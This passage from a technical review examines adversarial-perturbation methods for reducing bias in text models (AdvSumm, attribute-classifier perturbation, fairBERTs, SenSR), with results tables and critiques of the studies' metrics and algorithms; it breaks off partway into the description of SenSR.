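The effect may also not carry over to new texts. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, gradients got shorter on the training images as training went on but longer on the test images. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), gains in robustness are often specific to the kind of change used in training, so a model trained on synonym swaps may still fail on paraphrases. Similarly, training on gradient perturbations may not make a model robust to name swaps.

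### AdvSumm's set-up

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, tested the label-free design on models that summarise text. They treat bias as a failure to generalise, in which a model learns accidental correlations, such as the one between a surname and a nationality, and applies them where they don't hold. Earlier work had linked robustness to better generalisation, so they expected adversarial training to reduce several kinds of bias without being adapted to each one.

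Gupta and colleagues used two models, BART-large and Flan-T5 base, both small by 2026 standards. Each has an encoder, which turns an article into one embedding per token, and a decoder, which writes the summary from those embeddings. For each training article, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder's output and took one FGSM step.

The decoder then learns to produce the same reference summary from the perturbed embeddings, and the resulting loss is used to update both the encoder and the decoder. Training uses only this perturbed loss, unlike the FGM loop that adds a clean loss. The perturbation also comes later in the network than in Miyato and colleagues' method, after each token's embedding has picked up information from the surrounding words. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 768 coordinates per token in Flan-T5 base, each token's embedding moves by up to 0.28.

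Gupta and colleagues used back-translation as the comparison method. They translated the training articles into German and back to get paraphrases, which doubled the training set, and left the reference summaries unchanged.

### The nationality test

The first benchmark comes from Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, each of which states the person's nationality, and replaced the name with one from another country. For example, they changed the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard to "Naoki Tsukahara". The text still described an athlete from France, but BART generated a summary in which he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that contain such an error.

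The errors seem to come from associations that the model learned before fine-tuning. When Ladhak and colleagues had pre-trained BART complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of", it filled in the matching country for 71% of Asian names and 14% of American ones. Hallucination rates were higher for countries with higher scores on this test, with a correlation of about 0.8.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned on about 204,000 news articles from XSum, a collection with very short summaries, and tested on 71,763 biographies. They measured quality on XSum's own test articles with ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100 for how many single words a summary shares with a human-written one. All columns but the last give hallucination rates in percent:

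| | Overall | Asian | European | African | American | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.61 | 13.41 | 7.55 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 43.45 |
| BART, back-translation | 3.96 | 8.69 | 4.75 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 41.91 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 1.76 | 4.42 | 1.96 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.76 | 2.39 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.72 | 2.33 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 37.86 |

For BART, the overall rate fell by 69%, and every region's rate fell by at least half. Back-translation cut the overall rate by 29% but slightly raised the American and African rates.

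However, back-translation also reduced quality less. It lowered hallucination by 1.65 points and ROUGE-1 by 1.54, while AdvSumm lowered them by 3.85 and 3.43. Both methods therefore removed about 1.1 points of hallucination per point of ROUGE-1 lost. AdvSumm may simply have made the same trade-off to a greater degree. A run with a smaller $\epsilon$, tuned to match back-translation's ROUGE-1, would have shown whether AdvSumm is the better method.

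For Flan-T5, the drop from 0.76% to 0.72% amounts to roughly 30 summaries out of 71,763, which could be due to chance, and the African rate rose from 0.06% to 0.16%. ROUGE-1 still fell by 2.13 points. Flan-T5 had little of this bias to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the method fails on this model, but it does show that the method can lower summary quality without a clear reduction in bias.

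AdvSumm hardly changed the pattern across regions. In BART, the Asian rate was 2.4 times the overall rate before AdvSumm and 2.5 times after. We would expect this from a penalty that shrinks everything at once. Gupta and colleagues note that the rate rose slightly for a few pairs of countries, such as Great Britain and Japan.

Ladhak and colleagues had already found the same pattern without using perturbations. When they trained only adapters, small modules inserted into BART, the overall hallucination rate fell from 12.87% to 6.71%, and ROUGE-L, a related overlap score, fell from 36.38 to 35.11. The distribution across countries stayed essentially the same. Their rates are not directly comparable with those of Gupta and colleagues, whose unmodified BART had a hallucination rate less than half as high. But limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model is a low-compute alternative, and the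 AdvSumm experiments do not include it.

Copying is another possible explanation for the improvement. PEGASUS, a summariser that copied about eight and a half words in a row from the article on average, hallucinated an Asian nationality for 4.57% of the relevant biographies. BART copied about two words in a row and hallucinated one for 27.10%. A summary that omits nationality also counts as free of error. Gupta and colleagues report neither how much their models copied nor how often the summaries mentioned a nationality, so part of the improvement could come from more copying or from vaguer summaries.

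### The political-framing test

The second benchmark measures political slant rather than demographic bias, but Gupta and colleagues use it to argue that the method works across different kinds of bias. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) collected sets of three reports on the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a centrist US outlet, and paired each set with a neutral summary written by experts. A model has to write the neutral summary from the three reports.

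Their framing score uses a dictionary that rates words for valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are), both from 0 to 1. It ignores every word that also occurs in the expert's summary, keeps the remaining words whose valence $v$ is above 0.65 or below 0.35, and adds up their arousal $a$:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{w} a(w) \quad \text{over words } w \text{ with } v(w) > 0.65 \text{ or } v(w) < 0.35$$

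A model's score is the average over the test set, and a lower score counts as less biased. The formula does not divide by the number of words. A summary with four emotive words of arousal 0.5 scores 2.0. If the model stops halfway, after two of those words, the score drops to 1.0 with no change in tone. An empty summary scores 0, the best possible result.

Gupta and colleagues report a fall from 2.09 to 0.92 for BART and from 3.26 to 0.84 for Flan-T5. They do not report the length of the summaries or adjust the score for it. Their results for Flan-T5 at different perturbation sizes show why this matters:

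| $\epsilon$ | ROUGE-1 | Positive arousal | Negative arousal | Framing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.81 | 2.19 | 1.07 | 3.26 |
| 0.001 | 44.38 | 1.82 | 0.93 | 2.75 |
| 0.01 | 41.07 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 14.52 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the model has the best framing score in the table, but a ROUGE-1 of 14.52 means it has largely stopped summarising the news. A low framing score can therefore come from a bad summary. The published numbers don't show how much of the improvement at 0.01 has the same cause. Reporting arousal per hundred words alongside average length would largely settle this.

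The smallest perturbation looks more promising in one respect, as it lowered the framing score by 16% and ROUGE-1 by less than half a point. Without repeated runs, though, a difference of that size may not be reliable. Gupta and colleagues chose 0.01 and used it for the other experiments too. The row for 0.01 is identical to their final test result for Flan-T5, which suggests that they picked $\epsilon$ on the same 307 test examples they used for that final result, and this would make it somewhat too favourable.

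Lee and colleagues validated the score against human judgement. Annotators from outside the United States chose the more biased of two summaries of the same issue, and their choice agreed with the score 80% of the time across 50 samples. Lee and colleagues do not report matching the pairs for length. The score can also miss slant. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, the model's headline announced that President Trump would end DACA, a programme protecting young undocumented immigrants from deportation, while the neutral headline attributed this to reports. The summary scored zero for positive arousal, which Gupta and colleagues call clearly wrong.

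Back-translation did not help on this benchmark. It raised BART's framing score from 2.09 to 2.17 and slightly improved ROUGE-1. Gupta and colleagues still count it as a success for robustness because 2.17 is lower than the score of unmodified Flan-T5, a different model.

### The cost in quality

The abstract of *AdvSumm* describes the reduction in bias as coming "without compromising summarization quality". The results do not support this. ROUGE-1 fell in all four comparisons:

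| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, news summaries | 43.45 | 40.02 | −3.43 |
| Flan-T5, news summaries | 39.99 | 37.86 | −2.13 |
| BART, neutral summaries | 45.94 | 43.01 | −2.93 |
| Flan-T5, neutral summaries | 44.81 | 41.07 | −3.74 |

These are losses of 5% to 8%. Later in the paper, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that $\epsilon$ controls a trade-off between summary quality and lower bias. ROUGE-1 doesn't measure how much of the loss a reader would notice, because it only counts shared words and a good summary can use different ones. They report no human ratings of quality. They also give no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds, so the smaller differences between models are hard to interpret.

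On the news summaries, switching from BART to Flan-T5 would have reduced hallucinations more than training BART with AdvSumm. Flan-T5 without AdvSumm has a hallucination rate of 0.76%, compared with 1.76% for BART with AdvSumm, and their ROUGE-1 scores are practically the same (39.99 and 40.02). But Flan-T5 isn't less biased in general, since unmodified BART scored better than unmodified Flan-T5 on political framing.

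### A fault in the printed algorithm

Gupta and colleagues also describe a multi-step version of their method, based on PGD. As printed, each step computes the gradient, caps it at $\epsilon$ and adds the result to the embedding. Standard PGD also limits the total perturbation. Without that limit, ten steps at $\epsilon = 0.01$ could move a coordinate by 0.1, the size at which ROUGE-1 collapsed.

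Gupta and colleagues also write the cap as the minimum of the gradient and $\epsilon$, which, read literally for each coordinate, leaves large negative values uncapped. Their earlier preprint multiplies the gradient by a step size first, but its cap has the same two faults. The reported results should not be affected, because their experiments used the one-step formula with the sign function, where the limit on each step and the limit on the total are the same. But someone who writes code from the printed algorithm would be running a different method.

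### Other studies

Other recent tests of this design are hard to find, though several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, trained toxicity classifiers with FGM but reported results by demographic group only for a different method. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) compares formal fairness scores with and without adversarial training, but creates the training examples by replacing words with synonyms. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, fine-tune BERT models to lower the loss on whichever group of sentences the model handles worst, but do not perturb embeddings.

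The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a risk that adversarial training can unintentionally make fairness problems worse. The rise in Flan-T5's African hallucination rate would fit this risk, but the rate is only 0.16%, so it is weak evidence of harm. The case that label-free perturbation reduces demographic bias in text models depends heavily on one clear result, for BART on the nationality test.

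## Perturbing against a classifier that predicts the protected attribute

If the training texts are labeled with the protected attribute, researchers can target the perturbation at that attribute instead of at everything the model relies on. They train a second classifier to predict the attribute, then use the gradient of its loss to find the small change to the embedding that would most increase that loss. The task model trains on the changed embedding with the original task label, so gender or race becomes less reliable for predicting that label.

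Wang and colleagues published the main version of this method for text in 2021. They tested it on small encoders, the largest with 127 million parameters, and no training run took more than an hour on one consumer graphics card. Independent replications are hard to find. The released code, *Debias_adv*, depends on library versions from around 2020, so it would need some porting to run today.

### How the method works

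The task classifier and the protected-attribute classifier share one encoder, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. Wang and colleagues first train the attribute classifier by itself, which speeds up the rest. Each batch of texts then goes through four steps:

1. The attribute classifier predicts the race or gender for each text, which gives a cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{attr}}$.
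2. A backward pass computes the gradient of that loss for the word embeddings, and an FGM step turns it into a perturbation, $\delta = \epsilon \, \nabla_e L_{\text{attr}} / \|\nabla_e L_{\text{attr}}\|$. Wang and colleagues call this step "fast gradient value", but they do normalise the gradient.
3. The task classifier predicts the occupation or sentiment from $e + \delta$, which gives the task loss.
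4. The task loss updates the encoder and the task classifier. The attribute loss updates only the attribute classifier's own top layers.

The restriction in the last step matters because the encoder is shared. If the attribute loss also updated the encoder, the encoder would learn to represent gender more clearly, which is the opposite of the aim.

For example, a female surgeon's biography might have the two-coordinate embedding $e = (0.6, 0.1)$. The attribute classifier computes a score, $f(e) = 3e_1 - 4e_2 = 1.4$, and converts it into a probability of 0.80 that the person is a woman. The classifier's loss rises fastest in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), so with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the perturbation is (−0.3, 0.4). At the new point, (0.3, 0.5), the score is −1.1 and the probability is 0.25. The task model now has to predict "surgeon" from an embedding that resembles a man's more closely.

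The embedding was only 0.28 from the classifier's boundary, where both genders are equally likely, so the step of 0.5 overshot it. FGM moves every text by the same distance, however strongly the text signals gender.

Without normalisation, the step would shrink as the classifier became more confident, so the texts that reveal gender most clearly would hardly move. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, show that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

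$$\nabla_e L_{\text{attr}} = \pm(1 - p)\,\nabla_e f$$

where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct attribute. If $\nabla_e f$ is about equally long for both texts, a text with $p = 0.99$ gets a raw step 40 times shorter than one with $p = 0.6$. Dividing by the gradient's length cancels the factor $(1-p)$.

The method also depends on a good attribute classifier. If the classifier has learned only obvious signals, such as pronouns, the perturbation will leave subtler ones in place.

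### Results on tweets

Wang and colleagues ran the method on the sentiment task with the dialectal tweets. They used DeepMoji, an encoder pre-trained to predict the emojis in millions of tweets. Their comparison methods were random noise in place of the computed perturbation, and INLP, which repeatedly projects out of the embedding the directions that a linear classifier uses to predict the attribute. Each cell gives the accuracy and then the TPR gap:

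| Ratio in training data | No debiasing | Random noise | INLP | Attribute perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 0.12 | 0.75 / 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.17 | 0.71 / 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 / 0.31 | 0.72 / 0.26 | 0.65 / 0.16 | 0.72 / 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.37 | 0.62 / 0.16 | 0.73 / 0.09 |

The gap after training is about 0.1 regardless of the ratio, so the method removes the most bias where the initial gap was largest. Perturbing against the task loss should work worst in those cases.

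The random-noise column is the most informative comparison because it changes only the direction of the perturbation. At a ratio of 0.8, noise lowered the gap by 0.03 and the computed perturbation lowered it by 0.31. Wang and colleagues conclude that noise hardly reduces bias. That is fair at 0.8 but less so at 0.6, where noise lowered the gap half as much as the computed perturbation did and performed slightly better than INLP.

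At 0.8 the method also raised accuracy by two points. This is possible because the test set is balanced. In the training data, dialect is real evidence about sentiment. In the test data it is worthless, so a model that relies on it makes extra mistakes. Suppose for simplicity that the model's errors are symmetric between the two dialects and the two sentiments. The published accuracy and gap then imply the first two rows of this table:

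| | No debiasing | Attribute perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on tweets that fit the training pattern | 91% | 77.5% |
| Correct on tweets that go against it | 51% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 71% | 73% |
| Accuracy on a test set with the 0.8 imbalance | 83% | 76% |

The debiased model loses 13.5 points of accuracy on tweets that fit the pattern in the training data and gains 17.5 on the others. When both kinds are equally common, this is a net gain of 2 points. On a test set as imbalanced as the training data, the model would have lost about seven points. A balanced test set is the right choice if the imbalance is an accident of how the data were collected, but developers whose users show the same imbalance should expect lower accuracy.

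The two-point gain may also be due to chance. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their tables list the word-level method's accuracy at a ratio of 0.5 as 0.75 in one place and 0.73 in another. The drop in the gap from 0.40 to 0.09 is far too large to explain this way.

They also combine accuracy and fairness in one score, the relative change in accuracy plus the relative reduction in the gap:

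$$\text{RIM} = \frac{\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}}{\text{Acc}} + \frac{\text{Gap} - \text{Gap}'}{\text{Gap}}$$

The primes mark the values after debiasing. The method scores 0.357, 0.482, 0.650 and 0.814 at the four ratios, well ahead of INLP. However, a classifier that calls every tweet happy, with an accuracy of 0.5 and no gap, would score about 0.66, 0.67, 0.68 and 0.70, beating the method at every ratio except 0.8. The score weights fairness so heavily that a useless model can outscore a useful one, so accuracy and the gap are a better guide when read separately.

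### Results on biographies

The second test used Bias in Bios. Wang and colleagues placed a two-layer recurrent encoder on top of either FastText, a set of pre-trained word embeddings, or BERT. The gap is the root mean square over occupations:

| | FastText accuracy (%) | FastText gap | BERT accuracy (%) | BERT gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 78.1 | 0.184 | 80.9 | 0.184 |
| INLP | 73.0 | 0.089 | 75.2 | 0.095 |
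| Attribute perturbation | 80.1 | 0.082 | 77.8 | 0.092 |

The method roughly halved the gap with both FastText and BERT embeddings. Accuracy rose by 2.0 points with FastText and fell by 3.1 points with BERT. The method reached about the same gap as INLP but kept far more accuracy.

However, some or all of the increase in accuracy with FastText could come from a better encoder. The third row comes from a model with a recurrent encoder, which can use word order. All eight figures in the first two rows are identical to those published with INLP in 2020, which came from a linear classifier that received each biography as a single vector.

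Another experiment makes it more likely that the perturbation lowered accuracy with FastText too. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a recurrent network on the biographies without debiasing, using different word embeddings, and reached 81.8% accuracy. The comparison assumes that Wang and colleagues' network would have done about as well without debiasing.

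The encoder is a less likely explanation for the smaller gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a recurrent network's TPR gaps correlated with the share of women in each occupation at 0.82, almost as strongly as those of their bag-of-words classifier. Recurrent networks therefore show the same pattern of bias, although the correlation does not measure the size of the gaps. Training the same network without the perturbation would settle both questions.

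### Which design choices mattered

Wang and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time on the tweets. The place where they added the perturbation made a large difference. They could add it to the word embeddings, before the encoder, or to the sentence embedding that comes out of the encoder:

| Ratio | Gap, no debiasing | Gap, sentence embedding | Gap, word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
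| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Accuracy differed by at most two points. The difference in the gap may arise because a perturbation of the word embeddings passes through the encoder, so the encoder is trained to handle it, whereas a perturbation of the sentence embedding is added after the encoder. But the comparison used a perturbation size of 0.7 in both places. If sentence embeddings have larger norms than word embeddings, 0.7 is a relatively weaker perturbation there, and a larger one might have reduced the difference.

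The encoder also has to be trainable. At a ratio of 0.6, Wang and colleagues compared a frozen encoder with a trainable one for perturbation sizes from 0.4 to 1.5. The trainable encoder reduced the gap much more at every size. Its accuracy was still rising at the larger sizes, while the frozen encoder's dropped sharply. This limits the method for anyone who gets embeddings from a model they cannot retrain.

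Wang and colleagues found that updating the attribute classifier during task training worked better than freezing it after pre-training, again at every size they tried. They suggest that a frozen classifier's boundary goes out of date as the encoder changes, so its gradient no longer points along the demographic direction.

Earlier work on photographs found a similar decay. In *Towards Accuracy-Fairness Paradox*, Zhang and Sang (2020) used an iterated version of FGSM to alter pictures of faces until a gender classifier changed its prediction. They wanted the altered pictures to make up for missing data, such as pictures of men with arched eyebrows. In their dataset, women with arched eyebrows outnumber such men by more than 15 to 1.

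They first checked whether the alterations contained anything that generalises by training a new gender classifier only on the altered pictures, with the switched labels. It classified 55.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 5.7% when they switched the labels but left the pictures alone. Accuracy rose to 89.1% when they made the attacked classifier robust by adversarial training before altering the pictures. A perturbation against a robust classifier therefore resembles a real change of gender much more closely. Wang and colleagues did not make their attribute classifier robust, and doing so would be a natural improvement to try on text.

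Zhang and Sang then added a fixed set of altered pictures to the training data for other facial features. As training continued, the network learned to ignore the alterations, and gender bias generally rose again. To counter this, they kept regenerating the pictures as the network changed. The method for text already recomputes its perturbations for every batch, so it loses less from a fixed attribute classifier than Zhang and Sang's method lost from a fixed set of pictures.

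Zhang and Sang also warn that a step computed only from the gender classifier may move an example across the task classifier's decision boundary. The same could happen with biographies if the words that distinguish nurses from physicians also distinguish women from men. A perturbation against the gender classifier would then remove some of the evidence about the job while the training label stays the same.

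### Training without attribute labels

Computing the cross-entropy loss requires each author's race or gender, which many datasets don't include. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a version that needs these labels only to pre-train the attribute classifier. During task training, it perturbs the embedding to raise the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which is highest when the classifier gives every group the same probability.

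| Ratio | Cross-entropy version (accuracy / gap) | Entropy version (accuracy / gap) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.09 | 0.74 / 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 / 0.10 | 0.70 / 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 / 0.09 | 0.72 / 0.17 |

At 0.8, the entropy version still cut the gap from 0.40 to 0.17, about the same as INLP but with much higher accuracy. At 0.5, it barely changed the gap.

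With two groups, both gradients are multiples of $\nabla_e f$, so after normalisation they can differ only in sign. When the classifier is right about a text, both versions move the embedding towards the boundary by the same vector. They differ only when it is wrong, in which case they move the embedding in opposite directions. This narrows down why the entropy version does worse. For example, if the classifier takes a tweet in African American English for Standard American English, the entropy step moves the embedding towards African American English, which strengthens the signal that the method is meant to weaken.

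Iskander and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the dialect from DeepMoji embeddings 75.7% of the time, so such mistakes would affect about a quarter of the tweets. The set-up may also explain part of the entropy version's shortfall, if only that version used a fixed classifier. Wang and colleagues state that they fixed the attribute classifier in this comparison, yet the gaps in the cross-entropy column are the same as in their main results.

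The printed formula for the entropy version also has a sign problem. It defines the loss as $-H$, where $H$ is the entropy, and the perturbation step raises the loss, so following the formula literally lowers the entropy and makes the classifier more confident. Using $+H$ or reversing the step fixes this.

*MABR* (2024) is designed to work without attribute labels. It attaches auxiliary classifiers to several layers of the encoder, uses them to detect training examples on which the model seems biased, and applies adversarial training to those examples. The entropy version still needs enough labeled texts to train the attribute classifier.

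### How large the perturbation should be

At a ratio of 0.8, Wang and colleagues tried perturbation sizes from 0.1 to 7.0. The reduction in the gap grew quickly up to a size of 0.7. Between sizes 0.7 and 6.6, the reduction stayed at about 0.275 to 0.325, which leaves a gap of roughly 0.08 to 0.13. Above 6.6, the reduction shrank. Accuracy fell as the size increased, so they recommend the smallest perturbation that still reduces bias effectively.

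Elsewhere in the paper, they say instead that the method works best when the perturbation is between a third and two thirds as long as the vector it changes. For the tweets, whose embeddings have a length of about 4, they give this range as 1.2 to 1.8, although two thirds of 4 is about 2.7. To compare word and sentence embeddings, they used a perturbation of length 0.7, which is less than a fifth of the embedding's length and well below both ranges.

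Both recommendations could work on the tweets because 0.7 and 1.8 both lie on the plateau. They would lead to different choices on a new dataset, where nobody knows in advance where the plateau begins or whether there is one. Starting with a small perturbation and increasing it until the gap on held-out data stops falling is safer than using a fixed fraction, and it probably preserves more accuracy.

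### Why a gain is not guaranteed

A simplified calculation, original to this report, shows that training on embeddings with a weaker gender signal can make a model rely on gender more.

Suppose one coordinate of the embedding encodes gender. It equals +1 for women and −1 for men, plus random noise with variance $s^2$. The label is also +1 or −1, and its correlation with gender is 0.6, as when women make up 80% of one class and 20% of the other. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ moves every text's embedding towards the other gender, so the signal shrinks from ±1 to ±(1−ε) while the noise stays the same.

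Linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, weights a feature by the distance between the averages of the two classes, divided by the feature's variance within a class. If the other features are unrelated to this one within each class, the weight on gender is proportional to

$$w(\epsilon) = \frac{0.6(1-\epsilon)}{0.64(1-\epsilon)^2 + s^2}$$

The 0.64 is the variance of gender within a class, $1 - 0.6^2$. The texts are unperturbed at test time, so the signal returns to ±1, and $w$ measures how strongly gender affects the model's score.

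| Perturbation size ε | Weight, noisy signal ($s^2 = 1$) | Weight, clear signal ($s^2 = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 1.76 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.26 | −1.76 |

With a noisy signal, the method works as intended, and the weight falls steadily to zero. With a clear signal, the weight nearly doubles at $\epsilon = 0.5$. Half of a clear signal still identifies gender almost perfectly, so the classifier can compensate by doubling the signal's weight. On unperturbed texts, the signal is at full strength, so the larger weight gives it more influence. In this model, a small perturbation helps only if $s^2$ is above 0.64.

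When $\epsilon$ exceeds 1, the sign reverses in both columns. The perturbation moves each text past the midpoint, so women's texts in the training data look like men's and vice versa. The classifier learns this reversed association and then applies it to unperturbed texts.

Prost and colleagues measured a related effect on real biographies. When they applied a common debiasing technique that removes the gender component from neutral words but keeps it in words such as "he" and "she", the average TPR gap rose from 0.091 to 0.119. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, erratic gender components had been masking the signal from the pronouns. Removing them amounts to lowering $s^2$ in the formula, which raises the weight on gender even without perturbation. When they removed the gender component from every word and also gave paired words such as "he" and "she" the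 same embedding, the gap fell to 0.069 and accuracy hardly changed.

The plateau on the tweets does not fit the simplified model, in which the bias vanishes at a single perturbation size and returns with the opposite sign at larger sizes. Wang and colleagues found nearly the same reduction across perturbation sizes that varied more than ninefold, the largest of which was longer than the embeddings. A trainable encoder could learn to ignore the direction of the perturbation, and the length would then matter little. The units of a recurrent network also have bounded outputs, which limits the effect of a very large perturbation. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

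A partial reversal could also go unnoticed, because the root mean square gap has no sign. A remaining gap of 0.09 might mean the model still slightly favours the same dialect, or that it now favours the other one. Reporting the signed gap for each class would show which.

### Later methods

Gradient attacks have continued to inspire work on bias, including *Fairness Mediator* (2025), which draws on FGSM and PGD to weaken stereotypes in large language models. The closest relative of the 2021 method is that of Iskander and colleagues. They also follow the gradient of a classifier that predicts the attribute, but they change the embeddings after the encoder has been trained, and they choose the length of each step to fit the text:

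$$e' = e - \frac{f(e)}{\|\nabla_e f\|^2}\,\nabla_e f$$

To a first approximation, this step moves the embedding onto the classifier's boundary. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the step has length 0.28 instead of 0.5 and ends at a probability of 0.5. The method then trains a new classifier on the changed embeddings and repeats the process, because other traces of the attribute remain. New texts have to pass through the same series of classifiers, so predictions take longer.

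Iskander and colleagues tested the method on the same two datasets, ran everything five times, and compared each model with its own undebiased version:

| | Accuracy before → after (%) | TPR gap before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, DeepMoji | 73.9 → 72.9 | 0.302 → 0.092 |
| Biographies, frozen BERT | 79.9 → 78.8 | 0.156 → 0.099 |
| Biographies, fine-tuned BERT | 85.2 → 83.7 | 0.135 → 0.096 |
| Biographies, frozen RoBERTa | 79.1 → 77.5 | 0.193 → 0.095 |
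| Biographies, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 84.1 → 82.9 | 0.146 → 0.108 |

With RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, the gap fell in every row by between a quarter and two thirds, and the remaining gaps are close to those of Wang and colleagues. Because the method differs in several ways, this supports the general approach but isn't a replication. Accuracy also fell in every row, by 1.0 to 1.6 points. A small loss of accuracy seems to be normal when the baselines match, which is another reason to doubt that the perturbation itself caused the increase in accuracy with FastText.

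*fairBERTs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the gradient step with a generator network that learns to produce a perturbation for each text. The generator is part of a generative adversarial network, so it trains in competition with a second network that judges its output. It has to hide the sensitive information while preserving the meaning that the task needs. This design addresses the danger that Zhang and Sang describe, because FGM's perturbation against the attribute classifier is computed without regard to the task.

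On two real-world tasks, Li and colleagues found that the learned perturbations reduced unfairness while the models stayed useful. They also found it feasible to transfer the learned components to other BERT-like models trained normally. This would be a practical advantage over Wang and colleagues' method, which requires retraining each encoder. However, the generator brings back the competition between two networks. Wang and colleagues had chosen gradient steps to avoid this competition because such training is often unstable.

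## Limiting the perturbation to demographic directions

Adversarial training can raise the task loss while letting the perturbation move freely only along directions, such as gender or race, that should not affect the answer. Perturbing against the task loss in every direction also weakens the model's use of legitimate evidence. Perturbing against an attribute classifier is more selective, but the classifier's gradient does not depend on the task model's mistakes. *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) introduced SenSR, the main method that restricts the task-loss perturbation in this way.

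### Individual fairness and the fair metric

SenSR aims at individual fairness, the requirement that a model treat similar people similarly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in 2011:

$$D(h(e_1), h(e_2)) \le K \, d(e_1, e_2) \quad \text{for all } e_1, e_2$$

Here $h(e)$ is the model's output for the embedding $e$, $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $K$ is a constant. The fair metric $d$ measures how far apart two inputs are in the respects that matter for the task. If the fair distance between two texts is zero, the model must give both the same output.

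The idea resembles a method that social scientists use to detect discrimination. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, randomly giving each a typically white or typically African-American name. As Yurochkin and Sun recount, the résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. Two résumés that differ only in the name have a fair distance of zero, so any difference in callbacks is unfair by this definition.

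For embeddings, SenSR builds the fair metric from a sensitive subspace, the set of directions along which demographic variation lies. If $P$ is the matrix that extracts the part of a vector inside that subspace, then

$$d(e_1, e_2)^2 = (e_1 - e_2)^\top (I - P)(e_1 - e_2)$$

The metric discards the sensitive part of the difference and measures the length of the rest. For example, suppose the subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Three pairs of embeddings, each an ordinary distance of 5 apart, then have very different fair distances:

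| Difference between the embeddings | Part along the sensitive direction | Fair distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 3 | 4 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |

### Finding the sensitive subspace

Yurochkin and colleagues built their subspace from about 11,000 names in a New York City list of popular baby names. They assumed that a name should never affect whether a text counts as positive or negative, so every difference between name embeddings is irrelevant to the task. They subtracted the average embedding and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the direction along which the names vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They kept the first 50 of 300 directions. The procedure doesn't need race or gender labels for the names.

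For biographies, Yurochkin and Sun instead made a copy of each text with the pronouns swapped. They subtracted the copy's embedding from the original's, applied SVD to the differences, and used the first 25 of 768 directions as the subspace. For toxic comments, they replaced identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" with one another, centred the embeddings of each comment's versions on their average, and again kept 25 directions. If some texts have demographic labels, one can also train a linear classifier on them and use its weight vectors as the sensitive directions.

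The SVD approach estimates the sensitive subspace inaccurately if the texts or names in a group also differ in ways that matter for the task, and collecting more names does not reduce this error. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) bound the error in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*. Let $r$ be the variance along the weakest sensitive direction divided by the largest variance from everything else. The error is at most $1/(r-1)$, where 1 means that the estimate may miss a sensitive direction completely. The bound is 0.1 when $r = 11$, but it reaches 1 when $r = 2$ and so guarantees nothing.

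The number of directions also affects how much bias remains. Mukherjee and colleagues tested subspaces of 3, 10 and 50 directions with an association test, which compares how close two sets of words lie to two sets of attributes. With 3 directions, the association of white names with pleasant words nearly disappeared, its effect size falling from 1.36 to 0.17. The association of men's names with careers and women's with family fell less, from 1.69 to 1.24 with 3 directions and to 0.53 with 50. Even with 50 directions, a clear association remained between mathematics and male words such as pronouns, probably because the subspace was built only from names. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding gendered words to those names.

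### How SenSR trains a model

SenSR repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples $(e_i, y_i)$.
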